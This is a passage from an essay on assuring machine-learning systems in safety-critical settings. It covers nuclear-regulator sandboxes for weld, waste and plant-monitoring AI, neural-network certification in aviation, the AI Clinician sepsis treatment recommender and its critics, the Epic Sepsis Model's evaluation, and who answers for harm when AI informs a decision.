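The group did not think anyone could put a number on the AI's reliability, and worried that trying would encourage bad decisions. It recommended that designers assume the AI will fail wherever a failure could be serious. For the autonomous version, the group's main suggestion was to replace the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. This avoids most of the problem of assuring a network, because an engineer can work out how hard the arm can push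 and how much force the container can withstand without knowing anything about the network's weights.

The group also wanted developers to freeze the AI before use. It thought operators were unlikely to be able to show that a continuously learning system was safe to operate, and that such a system might conflict with existing licence conditions on plant modifications and operating instructions.

The second proposal was for an AI that helps decide which parts of a plant to inspect for defects. Human inspectors have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a defect. The AI could recommend extra inspections, or it could be allowed to cancel inspections it classed as unnecessary, which would spare inspectors some radiation. A wrong decision is harder to protect against here, because a wall cannot contain the effects of a missed crack. The group therefore proposed that the AI start by only giving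 advice, and only on equipment with no safety significance. ONR thought machine learning would be difficult to use as the main argument for the safety of the most important components, though it might provide supporting information.

ONR and Environment Agency also report a concern about accountability. The group wanted users to distrust the AI at first and challenge its output, but recognised that an operator might eventually have to justify overruling it. Such an operator has less freedom to decide than the term "advisory system" suggests.

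### Welds, sludge and mixed waste

ONR led a second project between September 2025 and March 2026. It involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, including Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. They discussed using image recognition for weld inspection and for two separate tasks in waste management. All the networks would stop learning before use.

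| Task | What the AI would do | Performance target | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting welds | Find defects in radiographs and judge which ones matter | 90% of the defects that matter, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews images with serious defects and a sample of the rest |
| Handling sludge | Estimate from video how runny radioactive sludge is | Right on at least two of every three drops | A qualified person decides how full to fill the container |
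| Sorting waste | Pick out particular items by sight | No items in the wrong waste category | A separate detector measures gamma radiation |

The weld target is the current industry standard, and developers can test it directly. Finding 29 serious defects in a row would be enough, because a system that found only 90 per cent of such defects would find 29 in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. By contrast, testing for hazardous failures in an aircraft takes 30 million hours.

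However, the developers trained and tested their networks only on images of defects, so the tests could not measure how often the AI would reject a sound weld. Such false alarms would create extra work. Missed defects are more dangerous, and they would be among the cleared images, which the radiographer only samples. If the radiographer checked one cleared image in 20, a missed defect would have a 1 in 20 chance of a second look. The sampling would therefore add little protection, although the result would not necessarily be worse than current practice, because human radiographers also miss defects.

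The waste-sorting AI is further from matching the existing process. Manual sorting puts no items in the wrong category, while the AI currently detects about 80 per cent of what it should. The gamma detector checks the items the AI picks out. If it checks only those, it will miss the ones the AI overlooked, so the operator would need another safeguard for them. For the sludge system, the developers had not yet created the training data. They will probably film drops of materials with known properties to create it.

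The companies have good financial reasons to continue. ONR gives estimated savings of about £20 million on a typical new power station from weld inspection, £100 million to £500 million from the sludge system, and more than £400 million from sorting if operators apply it widely.

### What ONR learned

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it based this finding on limited information. It added that safety would depend on the detailed design, where the system was used and how much assurance was built in. An independent team would assess any real application. ONR plans to review progress with its partners in early 2027.

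The project's technical findings help to interpret this conclusion. In some of the proposals, the AI had no significant role, and other steps in the process partly protected against its failures. ONR also cites a report it commissioned and published in April 2026, which found that researchers had not yet identified suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. The two conclusions are compatible because an operator may be able to show that a system is safe when its safety depends very little on the AI. ONR now sees signs that suitable system designs could make this possible in some applications.

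Several findings concern the operator's staff. To judge a waste-sorting network, an operator needs people who know how such networks fail and people who know what happens when an item goes into the wrong container. An operator that buys the network from a contractor still needs enough expertise to evaluate it, and ONR says this expertise is currently limited in the nuclear sector. Suppliers may also be unwilling to share evidence they regard as their intellectual property. The operator can delegate some oversight to suppliers but remains legally accountable, so it could have to answer for a component without the information needed to understand it. Habli and colleagues describe a similar problem for doctors.

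ONR also wants safety cases to deal with loss of skill and lapses of attention among staff who work with AI for years, particularly where a person is supposed to make the final decision.

There is no standard list of evidence for these systems, so in the near term each application will probably need its own. Collecting that evidence can be difficult because welders in this industry make few serious defects, so developers have few examples to learn from. They may have to use artificial images or data from elsewhere, and then show that these are suitable. ONR considers single-purpose networks easier to check than generative AI, since a person can look at a radiograph and see whether the AI has marked a real defect.

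Operators also have to weigh AI against the alternatives under ALARP. They can count benefits over a plant's whole lifetime, so clearing dangerous old waste sooner might justify some additional risk while the AI system operates. But little real-world data exists for such comparisons.

ONR suggests that operators start with strict controls, measure the AI's errors in use and relax the controls that prove unnecessary. In waste sorting, for example, people could at first check every container and count the mistakes. This would give the AI the kind of service record that conventional software already has. The record would not automatically carry over to other uses, so an operator that moved the AI to a different kind of waste would have to validate it again.

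### Looking for anomalies in a working plant

In October 2025, about 30 regulators, operators, vendors and technology specialists met in Toronto to consider an AI that would monitor live data from a nuclear plant for signs of trouble, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. This international exercise was the first full one in RegLab, a sandbox project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Participants developed a mock case for the AI's safety, security and environmental protection, using a representative application rather than a specific product.

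The participants expected such a system to detect problems earlier, improve safety margins and perhaps reduce costs. They also considered using it to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, which would leave less room for error if the AI missed a problem. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants insisted on several different barriers for this use. Options included checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a model of the plant's physics, and using the AI only as a second opinion alongside conventional analysis.

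OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says the participants considered explainability essential but not sufficient when a failure could have serious consequences. If an AI warns that a pump is failing and shows the vibration readings behind the warning, an engineer can check them. But if the AI misses a failing pump, there is no warning to explain, and the engineer may never look. A separate alarm for excessive vibration could still catch the problem.

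The participants also asked for independent checks on the data and tight limits to stop anyone using the AI outside the conditions it was trained on. They noted that giving regulators live access to plant data might shift legal responsibility, presumably because a regulator who could have seen a problem might share the blame for missing it. The exercise did not approve anything, but OECD NEA reports a recommendation that working groups write guidance on testing, training and the practical limits of AI.

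A later exercise in Korea gave the AI more authority. In May 2026, about 40 people from eight countries examined AI agents that plan maintenance, both under human supervision and fully autonomously, according to OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026).

### Cameras that look for aircraft and runways

EASA's joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, were closer to real products. The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, examined a camera system that helps an aircraft land. It produced a development process that EASA calls W-shaped. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and the matching tests on the way up. The W adds a second dip for the data and training, so developers check both the trained network and the version they install on the aircraft. The W-shaped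 process became the basis for EASA's guidance on learning assurance.

The second project is a real counterpart to the collision-warning network discussed earlier. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds other aircraft in camera images, including those without transponders. A 12-megapixel camera takes a picture, and conventional software divides it into small squares. The network marks possible aircraft in each square and gives a confidence score. Conventional software then links the marks across successive pictures and reports an aircraft only if they form a consistent track, which can filter out errors that appear in a single picture.

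The operating domain is limited to good visibility, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, which excludes the times when the sun is lowest. The camera would supplement the aircraft's existing collision-avoidance system. Pilots would see its detections as distinct symbols, possibly with a small picture of each aircraft so they could check the detection themselves. Cima and colleagues also consider a fully autonomous version in which a flight computer would use the detections. Without a pilot to look out of the window, another system would have to check whether poor light was making them unreliable.

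The published evidence on performance is encouraging but limited. In an example image, the traffic system detected several aircraft but also reported some false ones. Daedalean's own staff wrote the report for a related FAA project on landing guidance, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021). In a press release published by AVweb (2022), the company says that the system identified both familiar and new runways in flight tests. Recognising a new runway suggests that the network did more than memorise its training examples, but does not establish how often it would miss one.

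The hardware is another difficulty. Neural networks often run on graphics processors, and EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) notes challenges in showing that these processors comply with the agency's guidance for aircraft electronics.

Unlike the nuclear sandboxes, this work led to a real application for certification, which Daedalean submitted for its traffic detector in December 2021. The FAA and EASA each issued a formal paper on the project in April 2022. The company planned to certify the detector at level C in 2023, followed in 2024 by a level B system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. EASA was still expecting to certify its first traffic-detecting network in early 2026. The delay may have had commercial as well as technical causes, but it suggests that cooperating with a regulator does not make approval quick.

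### An aircraft lamp and a runway at night

ADIMA, a much simpler system, shows that small networks can also be hard to assure. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the system, which the team built at the University of Stuttgart to identify devices connected to an aircraft's computer. ADIMA measures how a device's voltage changes with current, and a network uses the resulting curve to identify the device. The team tested it on LED lamps of four colours and considered using it for cabin lighting, at assurance level D, and for emergency lighting, at level A. If ADIMA misidentified another device as a lamp and sent power to it, the error could start a fire.

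The network correctly identified every lamp in the training and validation data. When the team gave it data from motors and empty sockets, it wrongly named a colour every time, usually with 100 per cent confidence, because it had learned only to choose between four colours. It correctly identified only 83 per cent of artificially aged lamps.

Luettig and colleagues therefore placed a second network in front of the first as a runtime monitor. It compresses each curve and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is usually accurate for familiar devices and poor for unfamiliar ones, and the monitor correctly rejected the motors and empty sockets. But the later test data included a different type of green lamp whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The monitor accepted the lamp, and the first network misidentified its colour. A wrong colour is harmless in a cabin, but measurements of this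 kind cannot distinguish devices that behave alike electrically.

The team then assessed ADIMA against EASA's draft guidance and did not cover 13 of its objectives. Some of these did not apply to cabin lighting, and others required plans or independent reviews that were beyond the project. The team also had a more basic problem showing that the data represented the whole operating domain. It could list influences such as temperature and cable length, but had no accepted way to decide whether the list was complete or how much data was enough. Listing everything a camera might see from an aircraft would be even harder.

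The team also tried the Overarching Properties, a method that NASA and the FAA have supported. A developer has to argue that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions, and that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. This gave the team more freedom to choose its evidence, but it exposed the same gaps.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) applied this method to a more dangerous function. The FAA sponsored the study, but it does not represent FAA policy. The hypothetical system would keep an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown, using three cameras, each with a neural network. The researchers assumed that a failure could be catastrophic and assigned the system level A, two levels above the limit in the draft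 ED-324 standard.

Paul and colleagues used an existing network trained on images from a flight simulator. The images covered morning, afternoon, night and cloudy conditions, but the network's average squared error was still four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. The proposed design has cameras on the nose and both wings, which would protect the aircraft if one camera broke, but darkness would affect all three. The training images also came only from a simulated camera on the right wing. The researchers wanted to find out how to structure a safety argument for such a system, and they did not show that this network was safe enough to use.

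### Goals or rules

These trials are good evidence that AI can be assured in at least some cases, but weaker evidence that critical industries could soon trust it with much more. Most of the nuclear proposals gave AI limited authority, and the safety cases were mock. The participants also wanted AI to succeed. The stated aim of ONR's project was to accelerate its use, and the companies brought applications they were already considering. Trials of this kind can still produce negative results. The Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator, told ONR and the Environment Agency that many applications fail in its own sandboxes.

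ONR also concluded that Britain's goal-setting regulation suits AI better than prescriptive rules do. The law sets out what an operator must achieve and lets it choose how. A waste company, for example, has to keep radioactive items out of the wrong store, but it can use human inspectors, a gamma detector, AI or some combination. A prescriptive rule might require every part of the software to trace back to a written requirement. The sorting network would fail to meet that requirement even if the detector caught all its mistakes.

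The 2023 pilot supports this to some extent, because the two proposals raised very different problems and a single set of rules might have suited neither. But ONR was assessing its own approach, and no regulator with prescriptive rules examined the same proposals. Goal-setting is also harder without established good practice, because the operator has to construct its own argument and the regulator needs enough expertise to find the flaws in it. The sandboxes helped with both, but they took months of work and depended on special government funding.

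Aviation developers can propose alternatives to DO-178C, so the regime is not wholly prescriptive. Luettig and colleagues point out that doing so carries considerable risk, because the authority may reject the method after developers have invested in it. A detailed standard reduces that risk, but writing one takes practical experience, which developers cannot easily get until someone certifies their systems. Goal-setting makes it easier to start with low-risk uses. Someone must still decide how much evidence is enough, and an inspector may have to do so for each application without a standard to rely on.

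## A clinical case: an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis

In the nuclear trials, the AI mostly did narrow jobs, such as marking defects for a radiographer. Habli and colleagues chose the AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London, as a harder example for their article. It reads an intensive-care patient's record and recommends doses of two treatments. A doctor still makes the final decision, but the software does much of the interpreting beforehand.

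### Treating sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs don't get enough oxygen. Besides treating the infection, doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, and vasopressors such as norepinephrine, which tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

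Doctors have traditionally aimed for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluids first and adding vasopressors if the pressure stayed low. Habli and colleagues report that a single target now looks inappropriate and that experts still debate how to balance the two treatments. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, for example, describes a trial that randomly assigns patients to early vasopressors or to more fluid first.

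This uncertainty is why an AI might help, but it also makes the AI hard to test. A person can check whether a picture contains a glider, but nobody can look up the right dose for a particular patient with sepsis.

### How the AI Clinician learned

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes how Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed the system from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to three days of each stay into four-hour windows and described each window with 48 features, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and the fluids already given. A program then grouped windows with similar features into 750 "states". The researchers also divided the doses of each treatment into five bands, which gives 25 possible combinations.

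They modelled the patient's progress as a Markov decision process, in which the chance of moving to each possible next state depends only on the present state and the treatment. They estimated these chances by counting what had happened to patients in the records. Reinforcement learning then looked for the treatments that led to the highest score, with 100 points for a patient who survived for 90 days and minus 100 for one who died. The value of giving treatment a in state s is:

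Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

P is the probability that the patient moves to state s′, R is any points awarded on arrival, and V is the value of continuing from there. The factor of 0.99 makes later points count slightly less.

Suppose that, after a low dose of fluid, 10 per cent of patients in some state recover and leave, 5 per cent die, and the rest move to a state worth 60 points. The low dose is worth 10 − 5 + 0.85 × 0.99 × 60, or about 55 points. If a high dose is worth 43 points, the software recommends the low one. The software starts with random recommendations. It then calculates what each state is worth under them and switches to better treatments, repeating these two steps until it finds no more improvements.

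There are 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. The training set had about 13,700 patients with roughly 14 windows each, so each combination had about ten examples on average, and unusual treatments had fewer. Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. This keeps the software from recommending treatments that doctors almost never tried, but five examples are still very few for judging a treatment.

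### Whether it would have done better than doctors

The researchers tested the finished system on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. Its recommendations scored 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Following it would have put patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent.

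None of these patients was treated on the software's advice, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if they had been. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the software would have recommended. They assumed that the recommended treatment would be given 99 per cent of the time and that the other 24 would share the remaining 1 per cent. If doctors chose two treatments equally often, a patient who got the recommended one would count about 2,400 times as much as a patient who got the other, and these factors multiply across windows. The estimate therefore depends mostly on those patients. Doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid only about 36 per cent of the time, so few patients' treatment would have matched the recommendations throughout their stay.

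In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted that a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the original team's models. They argued that the scoring method favours policies that avoid treating very sick patients. If a doctor treats such a patient well and the patient dies anyway, the death counts against the doctor, but barely counts against a policy that would have acted differently.

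They also criticised the four-hour windows. A patient's blood pressure could collapse and then recover with a vasopressor within one window, leaving a normal average. The software might then learn that vasopressors suit patients with normal pressure. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low pressure.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the example involved a single patient and came from a different model, trained on far fewer patients. That seems fair, and the example gives little evidence about the original system. They also explained that the no-treatment policy scored well because the method evaluates it only on patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the AI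 Clinician can't have benefited from the same weakness in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

But even on this reply, the method can give a dangerous policy a high score. Komorowski and colleagues also accept that we can infer little where the software and the doctors disagree, which is where it would have to improve on them. In 237 of the 750 states, almost a third, doctors did what the software recommended no more than 5 per cent of the time, so the evidence there is particularly thin.

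The original paper also reports that patients whose doses matched the recommendations were the least likely to die. This might be because the recommendations were good, but doctors also give unusual doses to patients who aren't responding to normal ones, and those patients are more likely to die whatever the dose. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and needed testing on new patients.

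### Two ways the advice could harm a patient

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure but already has too much fluid in the body, with swollen legs and fluid in the lungs. A doctor at the bedside can see the swelling. The software has the blood pressure, the recorded fluids and the measured urine, but no information about how the patient looks. If most patients with similar numbers did better with more fluid, it would recommend more, which could make this patient's breathing worse. Habli and colleagues, who give this example, add that electronic records also miss fluid lost through sweat and breath. Those losses would leave a patient drier than the record suggests, so the software could also recommend too little fluid.

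A sudden change of dose could also cause harm. Suppose a patient needs no vasopressor at 8 a.m., but by noon their blood pressure has dropped just enough to put them in a different state. If the highest dose band scored best in that state, the software would recommend going from nothing to the maximum. Doctors normally change the dose gradually, because the vasopressor norepinephrine acts within minutes. The software considers only the patient's current state when it recommends a dose, and its training did not penalize large jumps.

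*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happened in a related model that used a neural network. Among 2,160 test patients, the largest possible jump in dose occurred at least once for 2.6 per cent under the doctors' treatment and for 35 per cent under the model's recommendations. The researchers then gave the model information about the previous dose and, during training, penalised large changes in dose. This reduced the figure to 7.9 per cent, still three times the doctors' rate. Not every jump would be sudden in practice, because a nurse could reach the new dose gradually within the four-hour window, but the software's recommendation would not have included an instruction to do so.

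Recognising the jumps as a hazard took clinical knowledge, but once the researchers had specified the hazard, they could measure it and make it rarer. The case of the patient with fluid overload is harder to deal with because the necessary information isn't in the data.

### The clinician's dilemma

A doctor who checked every recommendation thoroughly would catch many of these errors. But Habli and colleagues argue that a doctor who works out the treatment independently gains little from the software, while one who accepts its advice blindly has less control over the treatment and less understanding of the reasons for it. Philosophers dispute who would then deserve blame for a harmful recommendation.

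A doctor can choose an option in between, such as accepting the vasopressor dose but delaying the fluid, or quickly ruling out anything obviously dangerous without calculating an ideal dose. The software could also save effort by flagging the few patients for whom its recommendation differs from the doctor's. These compromises work best for obvious errors. A doctor could easily reject two litres of fluid for a patient already overloaded with it, but would struggle to say whether a slightly higher vasopressor dose was a mistake or an improvement.

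That difficulty grows as the software improves. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls it the "mysterious oracle dilemma". An AI can improve on standard care only by recommending something doctors would not otherwise have done. Without an explanation, they may be unable to tell a better recommendation from a harmful one.

A doctor deciding how to treat a patient needs to know why the AI Clinician recommends a particular dose for that patient, but the available explanation covers only its recommendations overall. Its developers estimated which features mattered most to those recommendations, and considered them clinically sensible. Jeter and colleagues objected that this does not explain why it recommended a particular dose, and the developers agreed that their method doesn't explain advice for individual patients.

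The dilemma also affects safety assurance. Suppose the software recommends a dangerous dose in 2 per cent of decisions. If doctors catch nine out of ten of these, patients receive a dangerous dose in 0.2 per cent of decisions. If tired doctors catch only half, the figure rises to 1 per cent, although the software hasn't changed. An engineer therefore can't establish how safe the advice is by testing the software alone. The safety case also has to cover the doctor's workload, training and reliance on the software. Experiments are needed to find out how doctors respond to such advice.

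*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) describes a workflow that would make the software's influence on doctors easier to measure. The doctor chooses a dose, then sees the software's recommendation and makes a final decision, so researchers can compare the two choices. This preserves the doctor's own judgement but saves no time, which is the first half of the dilemma. The team intended the workflow for trials and suggested that doctors could stop choosing a dose first once they trusted the software. Doctors would then lose this protection for their own judgement, which is the other half of the dilemma.

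Another approach is to turn the software's findings into a rule that doctors can understand. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when patients on norepinephrine should also get vasopressin, another vasopressor. The model recommended starting vasopressin earlier and at lower norepinephrine doses than doctors usually did, and patients whose treatment was similar to its recommendations had 19 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* quotes Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care specialist, as saying the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. But doctors can debate "start vasopressin earlier" and test it in a trial like any other treatment. They would lose some of the personal tailoring that made the AI attractive, but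 they would understand the treatment they were giving and the reasons for it.

### Checking the advice against known dangers

Even without a correct dose for every patient, doctors can agree that some decisions are probably dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four such decisions and counted how often doctors had made each one. The team included Habli and several of the AI Clinician's developers.

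| Patient's condition | Decision classed as unsafe | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than doctors in three of the four situations. In the fourth, where patients seemed to need fluid, the difference was not significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the software with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision. In total, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original software made 20,079, and the retrained version made 18,929.

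This evidence is useful partly because it restores some traceability. An assessor can trace a hazard, such as untreated low blood pressure, to a safety requirement, a penalty in training and a test result. The retrained software also kept most of its estimated benefit, though that estimate came from the kind of scoring method Jeter and colleagues had criticised.

However, retraining removed only about 6 per cent of the original software's unsafe recommendations, even though the team had defined them in advance and penalised them directly. A penalty makes the software less likely to recommend a decision but does not forbid it. A runtime monitor could do more, by withholding every recommendation that broke the definitions and alerting the doctor. It would need only a few lines of conventional code, because the definitions are simple limits on pressure, fluid and dose. The monitor would still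 miss dangers that nobody had defined. Festor and colleagues mention several that a finished system would need to consider, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

The comparison with doctors is also uncertain. Doctors left very low pressure largely untreated more than half the time, but some of these patients were probably dying, and their doctors may have deliberately stopped aggressive treatment. Others needed unusually high pressure because of a brain haemorrhage. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but acknowledge that some remained. If a doctor had a good reason that isn't in the record, the study counts a sensible decision as unsafe, and the software may have learned from that decision too. The team did not measure whether patients fared worse after the decisions it classed as unsafe.

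### Tests in hospitals

The developers planned to bring the system to patients in stages. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two British hospital trusts that received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The system would first run in "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, the researchers then showed batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. This let the researchers check the software on recent British patients without affecting anyone's treatment.

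The next study, XP2, would put the software on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. Senior doctors would say whether each dose seemed right, whether it changed their prescription and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The target was 64 participants, enough to find technical faults and learn how doctors reacted. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* lists the study's status as "unknown" and its planned completion date as June 2023. The sponsor last updated the entry in February 2023. Neither study appears to have published results.

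Even a successful XP2 would not have shown whether the advice saves lives. About 20 per cent of patients like those in the original study die within 90 days. A trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 18 per cent. The developers planned a large randomised trial after XP2. Such a trial is expensive but possible, whereas no one can directly test for the failure rates required of flight controls.

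AI for sepsis is easier to evaluate when a protocol already specifies the right action. In a trial reported by Clinical Trials Arena, 66 doctors treated 301 patients. Researchers randomly assigned some of the doctors to receive feedback from a language model on how well they were following a standard US sepsis protocol. The researchers could measure compliance by comparing each doctor's actions with the protocol, but they would need a different trial to find out whether better compliance saved lives.

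### Safety cases that change with use

A safety case written before a system enters service depends on assumptions about the patients, the doctors and the treatment. The AI Clinician learned from patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Habli and colleagues note that practice has since been moving from fluids towards vasopressors. A patient on a moderate vasopressor dose today may be less sick than one who received the same dose in 2008, and the software could misjudge how much more to give.

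Using the software can also undermine its safety case. The case no longer holds if it relies on doctors to notice bad doses independently and they gradually stop checking because the software is usually right. Records of patients treated on its advice would also be a poor basis for retraining, because they would contain fewer examples of what doctors would have done without it. Even if the software is frozen so that its behaviour stays the same, the way the hospital works will still change.

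Habli and colleagues therefore propose dynamic assurance, in which people keep revising the safety case with evidence from the system's use. For the AI Clinician, a hospital could record how often doctors reject its advice, how often it recommends a large jump in dose, and whether its patients still resemble those in the training data. If the safety case assumes doctors catch 90 per cent of dangerous doses but an audit shows they catch only 70 per cent, the hospital would have to restrict the software or justify the higher risk.

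This is more realistic than assuming that nothing will change, but it means using the system before all the safety questions are answered. Habli and colleagues accept this, and call for some consensus on how much uncertainty and loss of control is acceptable before a system enters use. Monitoring is also slow to detect the most important harm, which is an increase in deaths. A rise in mortality from 18 to 20 per cent would be as hard to detect as a fall of the same size, and even harder without a randomised comparison. A hospital would probably notice changes in doses, or in how often clinicians reject the system's advice, much sooner, and would have to act on those changes.

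Dynamic assurance also can't make up for starting with very little evidence. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective trials support fewer than 10 per cent of FDA-approved AI medical devices.

American regulators have adopted part of the idea. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for an AI device, describing the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

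For a future version of the AI Clinician, the plan might allow retraining every year on recent patients. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it made no more unsafe recommendations than the previous one on a separate set of records. Using the software on children would fall outside the plan and need a new application. The plan thus lets the manufacturer keep up with changing practice within limits the regulator decides in advance. However, it covers only foreseen changes to the device. Someone would still have to notice if a hospital cut its night staff or doctors stopped checking the advice, and update the safety case.

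### A sepsis alarm that hospitals did adopt

The Epic Sepsis Model spread much further than the AI Clinician. Its maker, Epic, includes it in an electronic record system that holds the records of 54 per cent of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model updates its estimate of each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes and can alert staff, but it does not recommend doses.

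Hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model by the time Wong and colleagues published an independent evaluation of it in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63 per cent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, and guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

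The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics. Epic objected that the study had used the model without first adjusting it to the hospital, as the company expected customers to do. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

A second Michigan study suggested why the alarm helped so little. Some of the model's inputs, such as orders for tests, reflect what doctors already suspect. When researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, a common test for sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing. An alarm that depends on the doctor's suspicion is not an independent check on the doctor, and it is least useful when the doctor has missed the problem. Both studies used patients from one hospital system, so the model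 may have done better elsewhere. Still, they show why a hospital should test such a model on its own patients.

The Epic model shows that weak assurance does not always keep AI out of safety-critical work. Hospitals adopted it with little public evidence, probably because it came with software they already had and left the treatment to doctors. The AI Clinician's developers published their methods and code, answered their critics and tested for specific hazards, yet there is no public evidence that their system has guided a patient's care. The AI Clinician's greater authority, as a system that recommends doses, may explain some of this difference, but Epic's commercial reach may also explain some of it.

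The AI Clinician shows that software can take over part of a doctor's interpretation while leaving the doctor formally in charge, and the related model's dose jumps show that this can introduce hazards that were rare under human treatment. One case isn't enough to establish how common these problems are. It also doesn't explain why aviation and nuclear companies have been reluctant to adopt AI, or even why hospitals don't use the AI Clinician, since it was a research prototype and no hospital could buy it.

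## Philosophical arguments about who answers for harm when an AI has made part of the judgement

If a doctor gives a patient more fluid on an AI's advice and the patient gets worse, the family will want to know who should answer for it. Before AI, medicine, aviation and nuclear power each had a standard answer, which rests on assumptions about what a person or organisation can control and understand.

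### Who answers now

In medicine, the treating clinician usually answers for harm. NHS guidance in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision when AI is involved, and warns that they may be legally accountable for it, as Lawton, Morgan and colleagues report in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). Under the Bolam test, English courts judge doctors by whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way, as the law firm Browne Jacobson explains in *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* (2026). This arrangement assumes that doctors can recognise bad advice. That is often reasonable when a colleague gives the advice, because both have the same information and the doctor can question the colleague's reasoning, as Smith, Birchley and Ives point out in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*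 (2024).

The international rules of the air make the pilot in command responsible whether or not they are handling the controls. A captain therefore answers for a landing that the copilot or the autopilot flies. The rule assumes that the captain can see what is happening and has time to take over.

In nuclear power, the licensee, the organisation that operates the plant, answers for harm. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects the licensee to understand and control the plant's hazards, which assumes that an organisation can do this even if no single employee can. In Britain and many other countries, the operator must also pay for nuclear damage even if it was not at fault, and victims generally cannot sue the supplier of a faulty part.

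These rules are useful because they identify someone in advance, but they do not establish that this person deserves blame. For example, a captain can be legally responsible for a crash that no captain could have prevented.

### Applying the two conditions

Habli and colleagues cite *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for the control and epistemic conditions. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish being able to change the outcome from guiding what actually happens. Suppose a learner steers right in a car with dual controls, and the instructor would have steered right if the learner had not. The car would have gone right either way, but the learner still guided it. Fischer and Ravizza think this "guidance control" is enough for responsibility, provided that the person's way of deciding is their own and responds to reasons (the learner would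 have braked for a pedestrian, for example).

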